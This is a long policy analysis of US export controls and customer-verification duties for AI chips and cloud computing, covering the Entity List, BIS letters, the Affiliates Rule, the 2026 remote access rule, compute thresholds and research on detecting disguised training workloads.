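In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the bill as a change in the law that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, but in the same announcement Moolenaar speaks of requiring providers to verify who their users are. Under the voluntary version, a provider would decide whether a customer was suspicious and whether to tell Commerce, with no duty to do either.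 Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

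## When does the US government judge customers itself, by list or by letter?

Under export control law, BIS already has a power like the one the 2024 proposal would have given the Secretary of Commerce. It can decide that a particular customer is too dangerous to supply, and sellers must comply. It does this by publishing the customer's name on the Entity List or by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that a product, use or customer now needs a license. Both restrict the supply of goods, software and technology, so for many years a listed company could still rent computing power. But BIS has used them often enough to show what happens when the government judges customers and companies apply its decisions.

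### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Commerce created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later extended it to other threats to national security and foreign policy. The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a name, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, and the committee normally has to vote within 30 days. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the President.

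A majority of the committee can add a company to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A listed company can ask to be removed, and any one agency can block the request unless a higher body overrules it. The committee also reviews the whole list once a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The voting rules make sense if supplying a dangerous company does more harm than cutting off a harmless one, but they also make outdated entries harder to remove.

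The committee needs much less evidence than a criminal court. Under the standard BIS set out in the Federal Register (2025), it must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS relied on significant risk when it listed Megaspeed.

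### What a listing forbids

Once a company is on the list, nobody may ship it the items named in its entry without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This restriction covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, or the final user.

The terms vary by entry. A seller may need a license to ship one company anything that falls under US export rules, but need one for another company only for items on the control list, with BIS judging each of those applications on its merits. BIS generally presumes it will refuse a license, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) press release, although sellers can always apply. A listing is therefore close to a ban, but BIS can still approve a harmless shipment.

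A public list is the easiest kind of rule for a seller to follow. The seller compares its customer's name with the list and doesn't have to know why a name is there. BIS can act on secret intelligence without showing it to thousands of exporters, and it publishes only a short reason. The seller has to trust the decision, and if the committee has made a mistake, every seller will repeat it.

A list of names does little to stop a company that can change its name. BIS can partly solve this by listing addresses that present a high risk of diversion, as *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* describes. A front company that later registers at a listed address is covered from its first day. But BIS has pointed out that some of these addresses belong to firms that provide registered offices for many companies, so an honest business can easily share one with a smuggler.

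### How a letter can bind a company at once

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Nvidia's rival AMD received a letter too. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that BIS had rarely used such letters until then.

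BIS could act so quickly because it didn't need a new regulation. Its published rules on military end uses already allowed it to tell a company that it needed a license if there was an unacceptable risk that an item would reach the armed forces of China, Russia or a few other countries. The letter applied this power to Nvidia. Publication gives notice to everyone a rule binds, and the letter bound only Nvidia, which had already received it.

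BIS also has a practical reason to act quickly. When some companies complained that the general chip rules of October 2022 had come into force too quickly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. Congress lets BIS issue even general export rules without asking for comments first, but such a rule still needs a definition that works for every seller, while a letter can simply name two chips.

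The letter became a general rule six weeks later, on 7 October 2022. BIS replaced Nvidia's product names with a control category defined by technical performance, which applied to all exporters. It then received 43 relevant public comments and issued a revised version in October 2023, with simpler calculations for deciding whether a chip was covered. Companies therefore got to comment only after the restrictions were in force, but the process at least produces a published text that newcomers to the market can read.

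The Trump administration has used the letters fairly often but has not always turned their restrictions into regulations, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

A sudden letter can cost a company billions of dollars. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, a chip the company was selling in China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter.

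### Judging a product or judging a customer

In its letters to Nvidia, BIS judged chips rather than customers. It decided that certain chips were too dangerous to send to China without a license, whoever the buyer was, so Nvidia did not have to work out which Chinese companies had links to the army. The instruction is very simple, but it treats an online retailer and a weapons laboratory alike until somebody applies for a license.

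The letters of April 2026 came much closer to judging one customer. According to the Reuters report, Commerce told several makers of chipmaking equipment to stop certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. US officials believed the plants might make China's most advanced chips. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients.

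A government verdict is most useful in cases like this, because outsiders can find it hard to tell which factories make advanced chips. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali advertised one of the two plants as using a much older process, and the other, thought to be under construction, did not appear on the company's website. A toolmaker might have supplied both in good faith. The letter identified the plants to avoid, and officials did not have to explain how they knew.

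The think tank FDD (2026) describes such letters as a quick way to halt sales to specific foreign clients. But a toolmaker that did not receive one would have had no official text to consult. The public learned of the 2022 letter from an Nvidia filing to investors, and of the Hua Hong letters from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, welcomed the Hua Hong letters but said they would work only if they covered all shipments by US toolmakers, including those from overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers.

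The committee that runs the Entity List can choose a letter instead of a listing. A letter avoids tipping off the customer and may cause less diplomatic trouble, but it applies only to the sellers BIS thought to notify.

### The year when some sellers had a letter

A dispute over chip sales between May 2025 and May 2026 shows how much this can matter. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to sell advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself was located elsewhere. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed this requirement for the most powerful chips. When BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

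The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had applied all along. By then, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms, in places such as Malaysia, may have been buying the best American chips for almost a year. Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, cites one unnamed chip industry source who estimated the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but nobody has published a count. BIS did not make legitimate data centers stop using chips they already had.

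Tolomia (2026) reports in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the government had already required it by letter to get a license. Yet McGuire believed that Chinese subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both could be right, because Nvidia's chips often reach users in servers that other companies build and sell, and a letter to Nvidia does not bind those companies. The letter was clearer than the public rule, but only Nvidia could rely on it.

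### Listed companies and their unlisted relatives

The Entity List is public, so it does not have this problem. Its weakness is that a listed company can create another company that is not on the list. Until September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" test. A branch of a listed company in the same country was covered, even under another name, because it was legally part of that company. A separately incorporated subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it too. Even the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company was normally not covered, although a seller still needed a license if it had information that the goods were meant for the parent.

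BIS wrote in 2025 that this could help listed companies deceive exporters by setting up new firms abroad. It had often had to publish further rules to add subsidiaries, and there was always a risk that the companies would create more. There is little good public evidence of how much they bought through subsidiaries, partly because selling to an unlisted subsidiary was usually legal, so prosecutors had nothing to investigate. A 2026 letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee cites Justice Department cases involving $160 million of Nvidia chips and $510 million of diverted servers. These cases show that smuggling to China is a large business, but not that the buyers were subsidiaries of listed companies.

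### The Affiliates Rule makes sellers trace ownership

On 29 September 2025, BIS replaced the old test with the Affiliates Rule. Any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies would face the same restrictions as its owners. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury, which had long used it for financial sanctions.

In a hypothetical example from BIS, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, so together they own 50 percent and C is restricted. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, although A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

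The committee would still decide which companies were dangerous, but sellers would have to find the companies that its decision covered. BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete. Sellers had an "affirmative duty" to determine who owned their customers, and they were strictly liable, so a seller could break the rule without knowing about a listed owner. BIS would consider that ignorance only when setting the penalty. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the new obligations "eye-popping" in *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*.

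BIS argued that companies should already be doing this work to comply with Treasury sanctions, and that they could buy ownership data from specialist vendors. It also admitted that the data may be hard to find when the listed owner is a private company. BIS added a warning sign to its guidance, Red Flag 29, for sellers that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine its share. Such a seller had to find out the percentage or apply for a license, naming the listed owner and describing its search. BIS, which may have better information, would then judge the stake itself. If it established that the stake was below 50 percent, it would return the application and say that no license was needed.

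When a listed company owned less than 50 percent of a customer, the seller largely had to judge the risk itself rather than just calculate the ownership share. BIS treated a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a sign of possible diversion that called for further checks. It did not say how large a "significant" stake was or how much checking was enough.

The rule came with a temporary license that let sellers keep supplying unlisted affiliates in some countries, including Singapore, until about the end of November 2025. Suppose the rule had stayed in force and the fictional Singapore company had tried to buy its 1,024 chips after that date instead of renting them. Neither the company nor its holding company is on the list, and Red Flag 29 wouldn't apply because the seller knows of no listed owner. But if a listed Chinese group secretly owned the holding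 company, a seller that shipped the chips without a license would have broken the rule, however carefully it had checked. Sellers would therefore have had a strong reason to refuse any customer whose owner they couldn't trace, including legitimate customers.

BIS expected the main change to the Entity List to produce only 170 more license applications a year. That figure probably far understates the work for sellers. A seller has to check the ownership of many foreign customers to find the few that are covered, and if it turns those few away, it never applies for a license.

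### Why BIS suspended the rule

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the Treasury secretary announced its suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025, although it was a BIS rule. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) by the Skadden lawyers Brian Egan, Eytan Fisch and colleagues. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it would return automatically.

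Days before the suspension of its expanded end-user controls for affiliates was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, the old test applies again, and a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is free to buy unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too or another rule restricts the sale.

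BIS had written in September 2025 that the old test was not enough to protect national security, and it never withdrew that assessment. The suspension was a concession to China, not a finding that the subsidiaries were safe. This is a serious weakness of leaving the judgment to the government, which can trade a restriction away for reasons unrelated to the customer. A seller can still refuse a listed company's subsidiary, but it will lose the sale to any competitor that doesn't.

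Some companies must also still trace their customers' owners despite the suspension. Ten days after the extension took effect, BIS issued the remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, whether or not the owner is on a list.

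## What do the 2026 chip rules make data centers find out about their customers?

For years, US export law required data centers to find out almost nothing about who rented their chips. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreigner who ran software on an American server had not received an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

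The reasoning was that export law controls items, and a customer who rents computing never receives the item. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad. Two rules issued in 2026 address this by attaching conditions to the chips. Whoever ships a chip, or later changes its use, may need permission, which depends partly on who will rent the chip.

### What an exporter must tell BIS before chips go to China

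The January 2026 license rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips going to China itself. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse these licenses. It now considers each application for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips on its merits, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Several conditions protect American buyers and have nothing to do with customer risk. For example, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers. The others concern the data center that will receive the chips and the people who will use them.

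The exporter must first confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes or for weapons programs, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to them. It must then get the data center's description of the customer verification procedures that will keep such users out, and send it to BIS. BIS asks for "rigorous" procedures but sets no minimum. The rule does not specify which documents to collect or what share of a company makes someone its owner, so BIS has to decide whether each description is good enough.

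The next condition requires the exporter to name the intended IaaS users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. These users must be listed even if the data center doesn't suspect them of anything. For a data center in China that rents to the public, this would be close to a complete customer list.

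If the data center rents out raw computing power, the exporter must also verify what happens to the AI models that customers train there. Without BIS's agreement, neither the data center nor its customers may pass the trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, to a user not disclosed in the license application. They also may not give a barred military user access to a model trained on the chips. A provider that doesn't look inside its customers' machines can hardly check whether they comply, but it can write these restrictions into its contracts and watch for obvious breaches.

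BIS and other agencies then decide whether to grant the license. Of the US rules so far, this one comes closest to having the provider collect the facts and the government judge the risk. BIS can compare the names with its own files, including intelligence it would never show a Chinese data center. It can also refuse the license without telling the data center which customer caused the problem.

The arrangement is practical partly because it adds few applications. BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year, with 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes each, which might cover filling in the form but not identifying a data center's customers. Officials can read 100 applications, but they could not review every customer of a large cloud company in the same way.

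BIS also gets its information indirectly, since the customer tells the data center who it is, the data center tells the exporter, and the exporter tells BIS. The rule lets BIS confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but American officials can't inspect a data center in China without the Chinese authorities' cooperation. The list also covers only "intended" users. A data center that hasn't opened yet can't name the customers it will win next year, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the list.

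The list also wouldn't expose a well-disguised front company. If the fictional Singapore company rented its 1,024 chips from such a data center, the operator would have to list it only after discovering that its parent was in one of the eight places. Its owner can't be traced, so BIS would probably never see the company's name.

### How the November rule reaches a rented chip

The November 2026 remote access rule was meant to address Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, a group the January rule did not cover. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so BIS has to administer a rule it did not draft.

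The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing, directly or indirectly, to Chinese companies or others from embargoed countries. The rule also covers Macau and treats Hong Kong as part of China.

In practice, the rule comes close to treating remote access as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm SemiAnalysis's work, describes it that way. Legally, though, the license still applies to the chip, so BIS has narrowed its 2009 and 2014 opinions without fully withdrawing them.

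The 2026 rules make two kinds of firm look at the same customer. A server maker shipping chips to a data center in Thailand must consider whom the data center will serve, which it can learn only by asking. Once the chips are installed, the duty passes to the data center. If it begins to supply significant computing to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty applies even to a firm that had no part in the original sale. It also applies when the American chips are built into a foreign-made server.

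The license test depends on which country a company belongs to, and BIS doesn't have to show that the company is dangerous. Tencent is clearly Chinese. A firm that has moved its registered office to Singapore while its managers and engineers remain in China is harder to place, because the data center has to work out where the firm is really run. Data centers must also look for any Chinese ownership, which is more than the license test strictly needs. A Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake would not normally be the ultimate parent, but the data center should know about the stake and consider what else it suggests.

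### When the computing becomes "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip and rounding up gives the number of chips needed to pass the threshold.

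| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | TPP of the fictional 1,024-chip order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chip eligible under the January rule | Just under 21,000 | 572 | 21.5 million |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 16.2 million |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 40,000 | About 300 | 41 million |

At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, 758 H200s cost about $1.6 million a month, enough to involve a sales team that can ask questions. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and the fifth rack takes a customer past the threshold for those chips.

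Unlike the running total in Egan and Heim's proposal, TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could rent 757 H200s indefinitely. Running continuously for a year, they would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly more than outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026, so the threshold may still work as its writers intended.

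A customer could also try to split its order. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, so the fictional company couldn't get around the rule by taking 512 H200s in each of two such buildings. If it rented 512 from each of two unrelated providers, each would supply only 8.1 million TPP and might see no reason to apply for a license. Splitting the chips would make it harder to train one large model on them, but would matter much less for running a finished model for many users. With Blackwell chips, the company would need at least four providers to split its order this way.

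Whether a data center passes the threshold can also depend on whether its Chinese customers are counted together. If they are, ten companies renting 100 H200s each would together pass it, and the operator would have to know the parent company of customers who each spend about $216,000 a month. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese companies from the rest, which would first require sorting customers by ultimate parent.

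### What counts as knowledge

A firm needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge". Under the general definition in the export regulations, a person knows a fact if they are sure of it, substantially certain that it will come about, or aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others. The definition gives no percentage for "high probability", but mere suspicion is not enough.

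Suppose a Chinese technology group secretly owns the fictional Singapore company. If the provider receives a shareholder list that names the group, it has actual knowledge. Without such a list, the provider is likely aware of a high probability that the group owns the customer if the group's finance department pays the bills and the customer's engineers use the group's email addresses. If a sales manager tells staff not to ask about the holding company because the answer might lose them the order, BIS could infer knowledge from the refusal to look. But if the provider asks and gets convincing forged papers naming a Singaporean owner, it probably has no knowledge and has not broken this rule.

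Exporters can normally accept what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires them to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added eight red flags in a December 2024 rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs. In the November rule, BIS goes further and describes "robust due diligence" on customers, including their ownership, as part of complying with the new control. A data center that never asked who owned a customer could therefore hardly rely on not knowing.

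The difficult case is when the provider asks properly and gets no answer. The fictional company's owner cannot be traced, but most lawyers would probably not find a high probability of a Chinese parent from that fact alone. The provider could accept the order, but it would be wise to record its questions and the answers, because BIS might later examine what it knew.

 

This is more lenient than the Affiliates Rule, under which a careful seller could break the law without knowing it. It also leaves BIS less informed, because the data center judges customers first and BIS judges only those for whom somebody applies for a license. These will mainly be Chinese customers who are open about their ownership and whose business is worth the effort of applying. BIS will learn of hidden owners through a later investigation, if at all.

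### Recommendation systems, existing customers and risky countries

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To use the exception, a data center has to know what the customer is doing as well as who owns the customer. That can be difficult, because one Chinese company may run a social network and also train AI models, and the same chips can do both. Without access to the customer's code, the data center has to rely on the customer's word, the contract and the pattern of use.

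Data centers that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to get a license, ending on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs each new generation of chips will take this threat seriously, but it is much weaker against a company that bought chips for one hidden customer and doesn't plan to buy more.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data center deals "contestable". Operators that rented to Chinese companies before November can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to rely on.

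BIS will also judge some data centers directly. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, as Stan explains. So a Singapore-owned neocloud will need BIS's approval to receive new chips, but an American provider's Singapore branch will not.

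According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The count covers only about two weeks and does not show how much of that business was Chinese. Some of it may return once licenses arrive.

### What Congress could add

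Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia would fall outside it, although older restrictions on helping weapons programs and military intelligence still apply. The identification rule proposed in 2024 would have made the Virginia provider verify that customer, but Commerce apparently never finalized it. As a result, a data center in Thailand may now have to ask more about a Chinese customer than one in Virginia does.

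The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips without having to identify a shipment or transfer. That would give BIS a firmer basis for the November rule if a company challenged it in court, and would let BIS write a similar rule for data centers in the United States. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and little time remains before it lapses at the end of this Congress. The November rule remains in force while BIS accepts comments on it until 19 January.

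## What can a provider see that an agency cannot?

Under the November 2026 remote access rule, a data center may have to find out who owns a customer and, if the customer claims the exception for recommendation systems, what it is doing with the chips. A provider usually knows little about ownership that an agency couldn't find in company registers, but it has the only firsthand evidence of how the chips are used. The quality of that evidence depends on what the provider measures and how much the customer can hide.

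### What the provider holds at each stage

The table draws mainly on a survey of providers' records by Heim and colleagues.

| Stage | What the provider can hold | How it gets it | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment | Names, addresses, bank and card details, tax numbers, login locations, device and language | Routinely | Much of it |
| Order | Chip type, number of chips, hours | Routinely, for billing | Hardly at all |
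| Running work, whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines and with the internet | Routinely, for maintenance | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Running work, single chips | How busy each chip and its memory are | By adding monitoring, which some providers already do | Only by changing the work, if the provider controls the measurement |
| Support | Tickets, emails, conversations with sales staff | Routinely | Yes, by what it chooses to tell them |
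| Content | Code, training data, finished models | Normally only with the customer's permission or under legal compulsion | Doesn't apply |

Governments have mostly asked for identity data, which is the easiest to fake. Billing records are the hardest to fake because the provider itself assigns the chips and counts the hours. Support tickets fall in between. A customer can lie in them, but a customer that asks why its training run keeps crashing has probably revealed what it is using the chips for.

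Six commercial providers, large and small, told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collected technical measurements to understand customers' work and optimize their services.

### From a bill to an estimate of training compute

A provider can turn its billing record into an estimate of the computing a customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

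Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The usual example is a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold for AI developers in the revoked Executive Order 14110. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilization, the run takes 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. That is 96 days on 30,000 chips.

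Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At the same utilization, the run needs about 28 million chip-hours, so 30,000 chips would finish it in 39 days. A rule written in chip-hours would therefore need updating with every new generation of chips.

The provider knows every term except utilization from its own records. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which takes the chips and hours from the bill and assumes a utilization, from an empirical one, which uses measurements of how busy the chips were. The fictional Singapore company's 1,024 H200s could perform at most 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months. They would perform 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 20 percent utilization and 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 60 percent. An agency that received only the bill could calculate the maximum but would have to guess the utilization.

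Even published estimates can differ widely. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At the H100's peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000. They may have assumed a lower speed per chip.

Total chip-hours also don't show what the chips were doing. The same total could come from training one large model, running dozens of small experiments or running a finished model for the public. The size of a training run is not a reliable guide to the model's capability either. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which did far better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions after extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10 percent of the computing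 used for the original training run.

### Telling training from other work

Providers can try to infer what kind of job a customer is running from physical effects such as heat and power draw. In research that Heim and colleagues reviewed in 2024, software could identify types of AI work with about 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would hold in a commercial data center, because the researchers in those studies had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

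Two experiments in 2026 did better and also tested what happens when the customer tries to hide its work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished one and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from labeled examples distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the non-training runs.

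That error rate would be a nuisance at a large provider. If 50 of the 1,000 large jobs run in a month were training, the program would catch about 49 of them and also flag about 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Since training a model is usually lawful, even a correct alarm only gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

Nearly half of the training runs in the experiment were disguised as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested the program on 20 families of disguise, each time training it only on the other 19. It detected an average of 95 percent of the disguised runs when the person hiding the work had not studied the program. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the disguises were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the program detected every run that used it. It also detected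 at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging for large orders, although the experiment never used more than eight chips together.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software used these recordings to distinguish between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

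The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Software that had not seen a given disguise before still caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule aimed at a telltale sign of training. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If the fictional company used them, it would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same work, which would raise its $13 million order to between $18 million and $42 million. A start-up would find that very expensive, but the secret buyer behind a front company might pay it.

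These methods may work less well in future. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and running a model may come to look more alike as the techniques converge. The two experiments also don't answer the question in the November rule's exception, because sorting jobs into training, inference and other work doesn't tell a data center whether a customer is training a recommendation system or a language model.

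### What the customer can hide

Contracts are the first limit on what a provider can see. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they need to keep the service running or the law requires it. A company that broke this promise would lose business even where breaking it was legal.

Encryption can put a physical limit on what a provider sees. Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data while the chips are working on them, so that even the company running the machine can't read them. In this mode, Nvidia disables all the H100's performance counters, which record in detail what a chip is doing, because an attacker could use them to infer a customer's secrets. A provider that wants to classify the work therefore loses some of its best measurements. The coarser readings that Rahman and Tajdari used may still be available, but a provider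 would have to test whether they were still good enough.

Customers no longer give up much speed for this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-chip B200 machine with the protection on and off. With it on, running a trained model was about 1 to 3 percent slower in a well-configured system, and training on all eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology and benefits from low figures, but their method was a straightforward comparison.

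Even with confidential computing, the provider still knows which chips the customer has and for how long, because it assigns them. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use did not rise in this mode, so a power probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested might still work, though they did not try it on a protected chip. The provider also controls whether a machine offers the mode at all. It could refuse the mode to a large, poorly documented customer, or have the customer use the same technology to prove something about its work without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues consider such proofs promising, but developers have not yet shown that they work in commercial use.

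### How Microsoft judged a customer without reading its data

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported allegations that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for such surveillance. The company announced a review nine days later. On 25 September it told the Israeli defense ministry that it was shutting off certain storage and AI services, as its president, Brad Smith (2025), explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

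The reviewers found evidence for parts of the newspaper's account in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. The evidence included information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft acted on it less than two months after the article appeared, without a court order or government instruction.

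The case shows that a provider can make a serious judgment from business records, but may need a lot of outside help. Buying storage in the Netherlands is ordinary, and it became suspicious only because journalists had reported what was stored there. Smith acknowledged that some of the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An agency receiving the storage totals would have had the same difficulty, and would have lacked the internal emails that helped explain them.

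Microsoft also already knew who the customer was. But an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek reported that the company would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. If a provider can't easily contain a known customer within its own service, it is unlikely to be able to track an unknown one that moves to a competitor.

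### Resellers, subtenants and split orders

When the fictional company orders through a reseller, the provider might recognize a training run from the power draw, but only the reseller has the company's name and payment details. One of them would have to share its records with the other to connect the company to the training run.

A customer can also resell computing power without telling the provider. If the fictional company sublet its chips to ten others, the provider would see one account with an unusual mixture of jobs. The provider might find this suspicious, but one research team running small experiments could produce the same pattern.

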